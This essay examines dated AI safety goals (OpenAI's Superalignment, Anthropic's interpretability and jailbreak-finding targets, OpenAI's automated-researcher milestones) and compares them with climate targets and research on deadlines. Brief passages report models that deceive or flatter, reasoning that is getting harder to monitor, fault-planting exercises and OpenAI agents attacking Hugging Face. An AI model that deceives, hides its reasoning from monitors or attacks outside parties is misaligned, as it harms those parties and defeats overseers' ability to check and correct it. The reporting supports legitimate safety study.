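At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres set another date, this one for AI as a whole. He urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) also led with the deadline. The UN's own news service, republished by allAfrica, instead quoted him asking states to "begin discussions" on the framework. The two versions are compatible, but only the first gives governments a task they could fail to complete by November 2027.

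He wants shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot afford these things. The list includes no bans, although he separately supports one on autonomous weapons, so states could deliver the whole framework without agreeing on any red lines. That would probably make it easier to negotiate, and much of it overlaps with what governments and companies had just signed in Paris.

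One year is a round interval counted from the day of the summit. Guterres connected it to the speed of the technology, saying that AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", but that principle would fit six months or two years as well. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so he won't be there to press for it. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, may take up the cause in the same period. He has said that he wants to broker a global AI agreement while Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027.

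## Dated safety goals set by AI laboratories

AI companies also set dates for their own safety research. Unlike the UN, they don't need governments to agree, and they control the staff and the budget. But they cannot know how long it will take to solve a problem that nobody has solved yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have each set 2027 as the target year for a research problem of this kind. OpenAI has also set dates for automating AI research, which were easier to estimate.

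### Superalignment by mid-2027

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Companies train models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers, and OpenAI expected this method to fail once models became much smarter than the people judging them. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", which explains why it set a short deadline but not why it chose four years.

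Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, explained the mid-2027 target in an interview with Filan (2023), *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. The team wanted a goal that was very ambitious, that it felt it could achieve, and that would still be useful if AI advanced quickly. Only the last of these criteria concerns when the danger might arrive, and OpenAI gave no probability that superintelligence would come before mid-2027. Once the date was chosen, Leike worked backward from it.

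- By mid-2025, the team would know which techniques could align an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as a person at this research. Most of the remaining work would be engineering.
- By mid-2026, it would have mostly finished building that system.
- By mid-2027, it would have used the system to work out how to align superintelligence.

Leike knew least about the last year of this schedule. He said that nobody knew what a solution would look like, though he hoped for some formal proof. He was counting on AI to speed up the work. If AI does a share *f* of the work and people's time is the only limit, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). Automating half the work doubles the output, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Leike was aiming for 99% or 99.9%, so the final year was plausible only if AI did almost all the work.

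The date also depended on how fast models improved. The team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and found it of little use for alignment research. If later models were no better, Leike said, the project would take longer, but superintelligence would also be further away. If AI advanced faster than expected, the team would have to change its plan. Filan asked about the worst case, where the models were ready on time but the alignment methods were not. Leike answered that OpenAI would have to tell the public, then see whether it could gain more time or should try another approach.

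OpenAI defined success as having evidence and arguments that convince machine-learning and safety researchers. This standard is reasonable, but experts could still be divided when the deadline passes. Leike feared that situation more than a clear failure. A company might have a system that is probably aligned but still worries a few experts, and it might lose a billion dollars for every week it waits.

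The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the four years. Leike called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But the pledge was based on the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company added more. If the total had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been 10% of it after one year and 1.25% after four.

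Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this computing power. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team ten months into its planned four years. Providing the computing power was the only part of the plan that OpenAI could have carried out no matter how hard the research proved. The team's end is therefore little evidence of whether four years would have been enough.

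Researchers, mostly outside OpenAI, have since built part of what Leike had scheduled for mid-2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers on ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. Each system searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and measured the result. The best methods reduced all ten faults and beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

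Chen and colleagues chose these faults because public tests can measure them. They left out problems such as supervising AI on tasks people cannot judge, the problem OpenAI's team was mainly set up to solve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), a summary of the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

About seven months remain until mid-2027, the deadline for the goal set in 2023. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) wrote that he considered most current models fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own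 work*). Nobody is likely to reach the goal on time unless automated researchers soon become useful on the problems that are hard to measure.

### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to work out what is happening inside a model from the numbers it computes. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted a tool like a brain scan, which would show a model's tendency to lie or seek power even if the model behaved well in tests.

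Amodei started from the date when AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist, which he thought could be as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it "basically unacceptable" for people to know nothing about how such systems worked, so the scan would be needed by about 2027. He expected the research to take longer. On its current course, he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035.

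Amodei therefore expected the tool at least three years after Anthropic would need it. He proposed to close the gap by putting more researchers on the problem and restricting chip exports to China. The restrictions might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to wait for interpretability to advance. Even a full two-year delay from 2027 would last only until 2029, so by his own figures the research also had to speed up. This comparison makes the goal look slightly less achievable than it is, since detecting "most" problems is easier than building the complete scan.

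Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features, combinations of artificial neurons that correspond to concepts, in one medium-sized model. They thought that even a small model might contain a billion, so they had found only perhaps 3%. They had also traced a few circuits, which are the steps a model takes to reach an answer, such as going from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei expected each model to contain millions of circuits.

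The closest thing to a test of the goal was an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Repeating this with many faults would give a detection rate, but only for faults that people had thought of planting. It is hard to show that a tool detects most of a model's problems because nobody knows how many there are in total.

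In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully explaining how models work. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months, such as finding the causes of bad behaviour and monitoring a model's internal activity. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

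One reason for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Interpretability is therefore more urgent than when Amodei set the goal. However, Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, reports that Anthropic considers its methods for monitoring internal activity too unreliable to be the main safeguard, although they can already help find problems that other monitoring misses.

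Anthropic can give up on a full explanation and still pursue the 2027 goal, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without understanding the whole body. The new priorities are arguably closer to the goal's wording than the old ones were. Whether Anthropic can still reach the goal depends partly on what "by 2027" means. If it means the start of the year, the company has less than four weeks and will almost certainly miss the deadline. If it means the end of the year, 13 months remain, and results expected in six to 18 months would arrive between June 2027 and June 2028.

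Amodei now puts more weight on delaying the danger. In 2025 he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," but by the autumn of 2026 he was calling for a slower pace. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, on the day Amodei published his second essay on the subject, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

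### OpenAI's dates for automated research

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed two further dates, which Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. The company expected to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. The Information described this as a "very specific prediction", while OpenAI calls the dates goals.

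On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post includes several kinds of evidence.

- **Use:** By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day.
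- **Experiments:** The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then.
- **Success:** Between January and July, agents generally succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded those it was unsure about.
- **Human help:** In over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once.

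The usage figure measures how long agents run, so Kahn was wrong to read it as three days of research output for each human day. The success rates come closer to testing the definition. Frequent human help doesn't disprove the claim, because interns also need supervision, but the figure for how often humans helped covers tasks much shorter than "a few days".

OpenAI probably met its goal in the loose sense it describes. But it set the goal, wrote the definition and measured the result itself, and it published no pass mark that outsiders could have used to conclude it had failed.

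OpenAI's September date was also a reasonable forecast. On METR's trends, the time horizon of the best models would rise from 12 hours in February to 24 hours, or three working days, between June and September 2026. On the slower trend, it would reach a working month at about the time OpenAI expects its full researcher, though OpenAI has not said that it used these trends to choose either date.

The full researcher would have to choose its own questions, and progress on that is harder to see. In 2023 Leike divided alignment research into running experiments, which he expected the whole industry to automate, and deciding which experiments were worth running. The intern mostly runs experiments. High-level planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents produce, and people set the research priorities.

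OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards its March 2028 goal but says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI that fully improves itself. It says it will slow or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. In July it paused one type of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In August it restricted work on Astra. Computing for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by moving computing to other models. Restricting one model may therefore do little to delay automated research as a whole.

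### What could support a completion date

Some dated safety research finishes on time. In February 2026, Anthropic set a deadline of 1 January 2027 for building an automated method of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match everything that participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks, could find together. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic describes its confidence as "moderate" and warns that progress "may be hard to predict". It judged the goal complete on 6 October, after comparing its system with bounties it had run between April and September.

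| Goal | Set | Due | Test of success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align superintelligence | July 2023 | Mid-2027 | Convince other researchers | Unsolved, team dissolved |
| Detect most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | None given with the goal | Tools not yet reliable enough |
| AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | OpenAI's own measurements | Met, according to OpenAI |
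| Automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | No pass mark | In progress |
| Automated jailbreak-finding | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Comparison with bug bounty | Complete, according to Anthropic |

The jailbreak team had good grounds for estimating a lead time because it already had a technical approach in mind and a result to beat. A steady trend in a relevant measurement also helps, as it did for the research intern. An ordinary work plan is enough to date a company's paperwork, such as the policy framework on the pace of AI development that Anthropic plans to publish by 15 January 2027, because it needs no scientific discovery (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

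OpenAI had weaker grounds for its four-year target in 2023. It cited promising early experiments, better ways to measure progress, and the chance to study the problem on existing models. These are reasons to think researchers can solve the problem, but they would apply equally whether it took four years or 20. Leike's yearly milestones were more useful because they would have revealed a delay early. The schedule was also demanding. If each of his three stages had, for example, an independent 70% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all three would was only 34%.

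Both 2027 goals served mainly to show researchers how soon their results would be needed, and Leike said the four-year deadline was meant to create urgency. Neither goal was a forecast. OpenAI wrote that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", and Amodei's forecast was years later than his goal. Setting a date this way is sensible as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate of when the problem will be solved.

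A company can't commit to making a discovery, but it can commit to what it will spend and what it will do if the discovery comes late. OpenAI promised computing power and apparently broke that promise. In its announcement, it did not promise to hold back stronger models if alignment took longer than four years, and Amodei only suggested in his essay that democracies might use part of their lead to wait. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some promises of that sort in other policies, which are tied to what their models can do rather than to a year.

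## Whether naming a year makes people act, and what a missed year costs

Leike wanted OpenAI's four-year deadline to create urgency, and people who name 2030 or the end of 2026 usually want the same. A single year is also practical, because a supplier cannot sign a contract to finish "between 2030 and 2045", and a parliament could hardly tell whether a minister had missed such a deadline. Defenders of target dates also think a date will get rivals to act together, stop people from putting work off and push negotiators to settle. Economists and psychologists have tested all three effects, mostly on students.

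### Coordinating around a known threshold

Self-interest may be enough to make people cooperate if they know exactly where a disaster begins. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four versions of a game.

Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips. The chips stood for emission cuts, although the researchers did not mention climate to the players. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip that anyone bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every player lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

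In the first version, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 per player. Eight of the ten groups reached it, and the other two failed because one player in each group bought far fewer chips than promised. In the second version, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups reached the threshold.

In the third version the loss was €15 again, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised wheel picked it after everyone had bought. The groups bought 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other had a 7% chance. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, three groups had some chance, at most 20%. None of these four groups reached the threshold the wheel picked.

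The players' incentives explain the collapse. Suppose the group is about to buy exactly 150 chips and the threshold is known to be 150. A player who drops one €1 chip saves €1 but loses €15.05, made up of €15 from the disaster and €0.05 that the chip would have returned. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, dropping the chip raises the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which costs the player €0.15 on average. Adding the lost €0.05 brings the cost to €0.20, so the player comes out €0.80 ahead, even though the chip was worth €2 to the group as a whole. Each player therefore wanted the others to buy more but gained by buying less, and 82% bought less than they had pledged, compared with 2% when the threshold was known.

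The same reasoning gives the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation should break down. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range *W* chips wide, a player has no reason to drop a chip as long as

15 ÷ *W* ≥ 0.95,

which means that *W* can be at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

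| Threshold | Width of range | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups with a range of 145 to 155 each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group suffered the loss. The two papers report the same outcomes for the first and last rows, so they probably share those groups. If so, the evidence comes from about 700 students, not 900.

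### Why an invented date is different

The game gives campaigners some support for announcing an exact threshold even if nobody knows where it is. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 but a group believed it was 150, the group would buy about 150 chips and have an even chance of escaping, while the groups that knew only the range had almost no chance.

But the bluff works only while everyone believes it and thinks the others do too. In the version with a known threshold, one unreliable player was enough to ruin a group. Governments can read the full range in the same scientific reports that campaigners quote. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted their threshold to come from science because one picked by politicians would not have been credible.

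A target year is also less directly tied to the danger than the threshold in the game, which was a number of chips. Turning a temperature or a carbon budget into a year requires forecasting emissions and the climate's response, and each forecast widens the range of possible years.

Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero before countries' incentives changed, and that it never would. His formula is less strict, because players can tolerate a wider range when the loss is larger. If each player stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be 158 chips, and a range of 100 to 200 would no longer give anyone a reason to cheat. Governments might therefore cooperate despite wide uncertainty if they believed the loss would be large enough compared with the cost of preventing it. The experiments did not test losses that large.

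Giving an honest range also has some value. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none. In a similar game, uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know the probabilities, and groups coped better when members signalled early that they would contribute a fair share. This is a reason to publish the probabilities behind a date.

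Ten students with equal budgets who make one decision are a poor model of governments, which differ in wealth, act repeatedly and answer to voters. Barrett and Dannenberg suggested in 2012 that countries might emit more in 2020 than they had pledged after the Copenhagen climate summit. But in its 2020 report on the emissions gap, UNEP expected the G20 countries together to do better than those pledges, which it called modest. Like the students, governments had promised too little, but as a group they did not break their promises as the students had.

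Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using treaties to make the consequences of not cooperating certain. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so a government knew what it would lose by refusing to join, however uncertain the damage to the ozone layer was. On this view, countries cooperated because of the penalty, and the dates set out what they had to do and when.

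### Deadlines and putting work off

The journal *Psychological Science* retracted the best-known evidence that deadlines improve performance, Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002), on 2 September 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). The paper reported an experiment in which 60 students had three weeks to proofread three texts. It reported that students with weekly deadlines made 136 corrections on average, while those with a single deadline at the end made 71.

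On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2026) reported in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 people in the group with one final deadline had exactly the same score as another person on each of the three texts. People who did well on one text were hardly more likely to do well on the next. Uri and colleagues believe that someone tampered with the data or made them up. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction. Ariely has said that the data cannot be trusted and that he is not sure how this happened.

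An independent repeat of the experiment had already failed to reproduce the original result. In *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"*, Hyndman and Bisin (2025) assigned 124 participants to weekly deadlines, deadlines of their own choosing or one final deadline. The three groups did not differ significantly in errors found, days late or money earned. An earlier run with 120 people gave almost the same result. Many participants never finished, and even the group with weekly deadlines submitted only 52% of its tasks.

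This rules out an effect as large as the one in the 2002 paper, but not a modest one. Hyndman and Bisin calculated their sample size from the original effect sizes, which were implausibly large. With about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small benefit.

Two other experiments suggest that intermediate deadlines can do harm. Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011) offered students $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. More than 60% succeeded when they could spread the hours as they liked, but only about 40% did when they also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. In an earlier experiment by Bisin and Hyndman, participants with deadlines, who could not submit a task late, finished fewer tasks than those without. Many waited until the deadline was close and then found the work harder than they had expected.

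People still want deadlines. When Hyndman and Bisin let participants choose, about nine in ten set themselves binding deadlines, spread over the three weeks. Wertenbroch also distinguishes the demand for deadlines, which the new experiment confirmed, from their effect, which it did not. The popularity of target years among governments and companies is therefore not evidence that target years work.

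These results are weak evidence of how a government responds to a date. A student who delays suffers the consequences within weeks, whereas a minister who delays cutting emissions usually leaves them to a successor. Intermediate dates also let outsiders check a government's progress, a purpose they did not serve for the students. Auditors used them this way in the Year 2000 programme, and agencies reported most of their critical systems ready by the March 1999 deadline. But the fault itself was due nine months later, so the result does not show what the March deadline would have achieved alone.

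### Agreements at the last minute

The evidence is firmer that negotiators settle just before a deadline. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker had pairs of people bargain for a fixed time and found that agreements bunched near the end. Changing the details of the game affected what people agreed to much more than this bunching. Similarly, in a sample of court cases that Williams described in 1983, 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of trial.

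The bunching of agreements just before a deadline doesn't show whether the deadline made agreement more likely. Negotiators who know they have a year may hold back their best offer until the last month.

A very short deadline can also prevent agreement. At Bilkent University in Turkey, 360 students bargained in pairs over how to divide a salary budget. In each pair, the student who had scored better on a quiz had a claim to the larger share, while the other could argue for an equal split. If they failed to agree in time, both got nothing.

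| Time to agree | Pairs that failed |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.5% |
| 90 seconds | 31.4% |
| 45 seconds | 38.1% |

Pairs under pressure still had time for several offers and counter-offers, so slow typing did not cause the failures to agree. Time pressure mattered more for pairs whose first proposals were far apart. In many earlier studies, tight deadlines made people more willing to concede, so the effect probably depends on how much people disagree at the start. Pairs that did agree reached broadly similar terms whatever the time limit.

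The main lesson for treaties is that a deadline is stronger when missing it carries a penalty. A pair of students who run out of time lose their money, and litigants who fail to settle face a trial, but governments that miss a date they set themselves usually just keep talking. No government will lose anything on 1 January 2027 if there is still no agreement on red lines for AI. A meeting held only once every five years is a stronger deadline because negotiators who miss it lose an opportunity, but even that did not produce a treaty on autonomous weapons.

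### When a warning turns out false

In 2019, critics worried that missed climate deadlines would damage trust in scientists. Weather forecasting has a close parallel in tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms in the United States. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes that struck places with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal.

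That effect is large, but Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Later surveys asked people what they do, and the results conflict. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people sheltered. Respondents overestimated how accurate warnings were, and those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

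In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn avoided some of these problems by running an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes recommended salt when no frost followed. A very high rate of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved the decisions and participants' willingness to follow the advice.

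This result matters for cautious deadlines because most of them will look like false alarms. If a deadline is set at the year by which a danger has a 10% chance of arriving, that year will usually pass without the danger, and critics can then wrongly say the forecast failed. The person who set the date can answer them much better if the original announcement included the 10% figure.

Admitting uncertainty can increase trust in scientists, although they sometimes fear it will do the opposite. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed forecasts of sea-level rise to a national sample of Americans. Readers trusted the scientists more when the forecast included a best and a worst case, but the gain disappeared when scientists added that nobody could predict the full effects because of storm surges.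 A bounded range is therefore easier to defend than a warning that anything could happen.

People in some counties hear several tornado warnings a year and can learn how often a tornado follows. A warning about 2030 has only one outcome, many years later, when few people will remember its exact wording. Evidence about tornado warnings therefore can't show whether a single failure would count for more because it is so prominent, or for less because the public has lost interest by then.

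### Slogans, missed dates and trust

The protests that followed the "twelve years" slogan are weak evidence that it worked, because too much else happened at the same time. The closest large experiment tested frightening climate messages instead of deadlines. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 kinds of message and exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Bleak information about the consequences of warming raised people's willingness to share climate information by 12%. But none of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less.

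This fits what happened to the slogan, which spread extremely well. It also suggests that a message's popularity is a poor guide to whether people will act on it. But reading for a few minutes is very different from joining a movement, and protesters may affect emissions more by changing policy than by cutting their own. The number may have influenced governments, but this is unproven.

Among the critics, neither Allen nor Asayama and colleagues measured the loss of trust they feared. Most people who hear that the world has passed 1.5 °C will also hear about heatwaves and floods, which may strengthen their trust in the original warning. A failed target also differs from a failed forecast, because the public has more reason to blame governments than scientists if emissions do not fall by the promised year.

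AI researchers have lost funding after failed forecasts. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and judged that it had not produced the major impact its researchers had promised. British funders then withdrew support from most university research on AI. Lighthill also had technical objections, so the missed promises were not the only cause. These forecasts were promises, and funders who had paid for results may be less forgiving than a public that has heard a warning.

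The year in the title of *AI 2027* begins in less than four weeks. Many people who know the title will not know that Kokotajlo's own forecast is now later. If 2027 ends without a superhuman programmer, researchers will have one of the first chances to see whether missing a famous AI date makes the public less willing to listen to the next one. They would have to measure trust before the year ends to have a baseline.

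## Climate and AI dates compared

Climate policy has used numerical limits for decades, and several writers think AI policy should learn from them. One proposed an AI counterpart to the 2 °C limit. Others recommend imitating climate policy's patience or its early start, while a climate campaigner warns people in AI safety against repeating climate policy's mistakes. Both fields also calculate dates with very short formulas, so readers can test how much each date depends on its inputs.

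### A speed limit modelled on 2 °C

Two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, proposed that the maximum computing power used to train a single AI model should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so this allows growth of 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. Nardo deliberately left out a policy and a justification so that governments, companies and campaigners could unite behind the number even if they disagreed about policies and reasons.

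Knutti and colleagues found that no scientific assessment had recommended 2 °C either. But scientists had studied how 2 °C of warming would affect harvests, ice and coasts, while nobody had comparable evidence about the effects of a given amount of AI training. The figure of 0.2 did have a precedent, as it was roughly the growth rate before 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet started the current AI boom.

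The starting point mattered as much as the rate. Nardo set the limit at 10²⁴ operations on 1 January 2022, a date already in the past, so that nobody could win a looser limit by delaying negotiations. OpenAI had used an estimated 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, 28 times as many. The limit would take

log₁₀(28) ÷ 0.2 = 7.2 years

to rise that far, so OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 until March 2029. If the limit had started from GPT-4 instead, it would have allowed every later model six years sooner. Actual growth was about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. From Nardo's starting point, that rate leads to 10²⁷ operations at the beginning of 2027, a size that the limit would not have allowed until 2037.

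One commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* feared that better chips would leave a growing amount of computing power unused, so that anyone who broke the limit could leap far ahead. Nardo's limit would grow slightly faster than chips improve, which would slowly reduce this danger. Another commenter thought companies without a model like GPT-4 would never agree to stay behind OpenAI until 2029. Nardo cited the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which let a few countries keep their weapons, but the commenter replied that those countries could threaten anyone who refused to comply.

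Training methods also improve, so the same computing power produces a better model each year. Nardo's definition therefore counts a threefold gain in efficiency as a threefold increase in computing power, which makes the limit much stricter than it looks. If efficiency tripled every year, a company already at the limit would have to cut the actual computing power in its largest training run by almost half each year. One reader suggested limiting the average improvement on a set of standard tests instead. That would measure ability more directly, but it would encourage companies to develop abilities that the tests don't cover.

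A more basic problem with the comparison is that the 2 °C limit applies to total warming, while Nardo's limit applies to the speed of growth. As another commenter noted, climate targets don't include a fixed temperature increase per decade. Nardo's limit would let the largest training run grow about 400,000-fold between 2022 and 2050. If some amount of training in that range makes a model dangerous, the limit only postpones the danger. The delay could be long, since growth that would have taken ten years at the 2023 rate would take 25. Like the slowdown that Amodei later proposed, the delay would help only if researchers used the extra time well.

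### Lessons and warnings

A 2023 essay, *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, recommends patience. In 1975 solar panels cost about 400 times as much as they do now, and few of today's remedies for climate change were practical. Campaigners spent decades building organisations and relationships with politicians, and governments could act once the technology was cheap enough. The essay advises people worried about AI to do the same, because the really serious risks would come only in the medium and long term.

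That advice to spend decades preparing assumes that dangerous AI is decades away, and following it would be a mistake if such AI arrives in 2028. The author recognises that AI will probably move faster than climate change and says that either safety work must therefore speed up or regulators must slow AI down.

In *After Paris* (2025), Jared Perlo draws almost the opposite lesson, that governments can start negotiating about AI while experts still disagree. Perlo was then an analyst at the French Center for AI Safety, which helped launch the campaign for AI red lines seven months later. He argues that governments began climate talks before scientists had reached a strong consensus. They held the first annual UN climate conference in 1995 and adopted the Kyoto Protocol, with binding cuts for industrialised countries, two years later. By his account, the consensus became extremely strong only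 around 2001.

The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, partly because China had no obligation to cut emissions, and many countries missed their targets. Countries needed 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement. Perlo sees this slowness as a reason to start on AI immediately, but an AI treaty that took as long would arrive after almost every date that AI forecasters consider dangerous. The Montreal Protocol is a more hopeful precedent, although its negotiators had to deal with far fewer companies and uses than climate negotiators.

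One of the five lessons a climate campaigner draws in *Notes from the other existential risk* is about the targets themselves: "We built a cliff that wasn't there". The campaigner accepts that the 1.5 °C target focused attention and gave advocates a standard to hold governments to. But many people came to think that everything would be lost beyond it. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that they had not failed and that every fraction of a degree still mattered.

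The campaigner thinks AI researchers make the same mistake when they argue about which year artificial general intelligence will arrive. The essay recommends looking for preparations that would help under any forecast. This is good advice for measures such as reporting incidents or testing models, which are cheap enough to start now. It doesn't help a government decide when to impose a costly halt, because halting in 2027 is a different policy from halting in 2037.

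Both essays also explain the limits of the comparison. AI should be easier to control because a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two countries matter most, whereas climate change has billions of emitters. But AI may offer benefits, such as a cure for cancer, that nobody expected from fossil fuels. Clean energy can also now be cheaper than fossil fuels, while safe AI may never be more profitable than unsafe AI. The 2023 essay therefore suggests that controls on nuclear weapons may be a better model.

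### How far each date moves

The carbon-budget formula divides the remaining budget by yearly emissions. The AI formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings between the current time horizon and a chosen target. Changing one input at a time shows which affects the result most.

Forster and colleagues estimate that, from the start of 2026, people could emit 130 billion tonnes of CO2 and still have an even chance of staying within 1.5 °C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that budget runs out in early 2029. The AI date is based on METR's November 2026 results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working year, or 2,000 hours, after 5.6 more doublings, in summer 2028.

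Most of the climate ranges come from the two assessments used for the budget, including the 2018 margin for past warming. The temperature range covers the two limits in the Paris Agreement, 1.5 °C and 2 °C. Since 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 cause about 0.45 °C of warming, raising the limit by half a degree adds roughly 1,110 billion tonnes to the budget.

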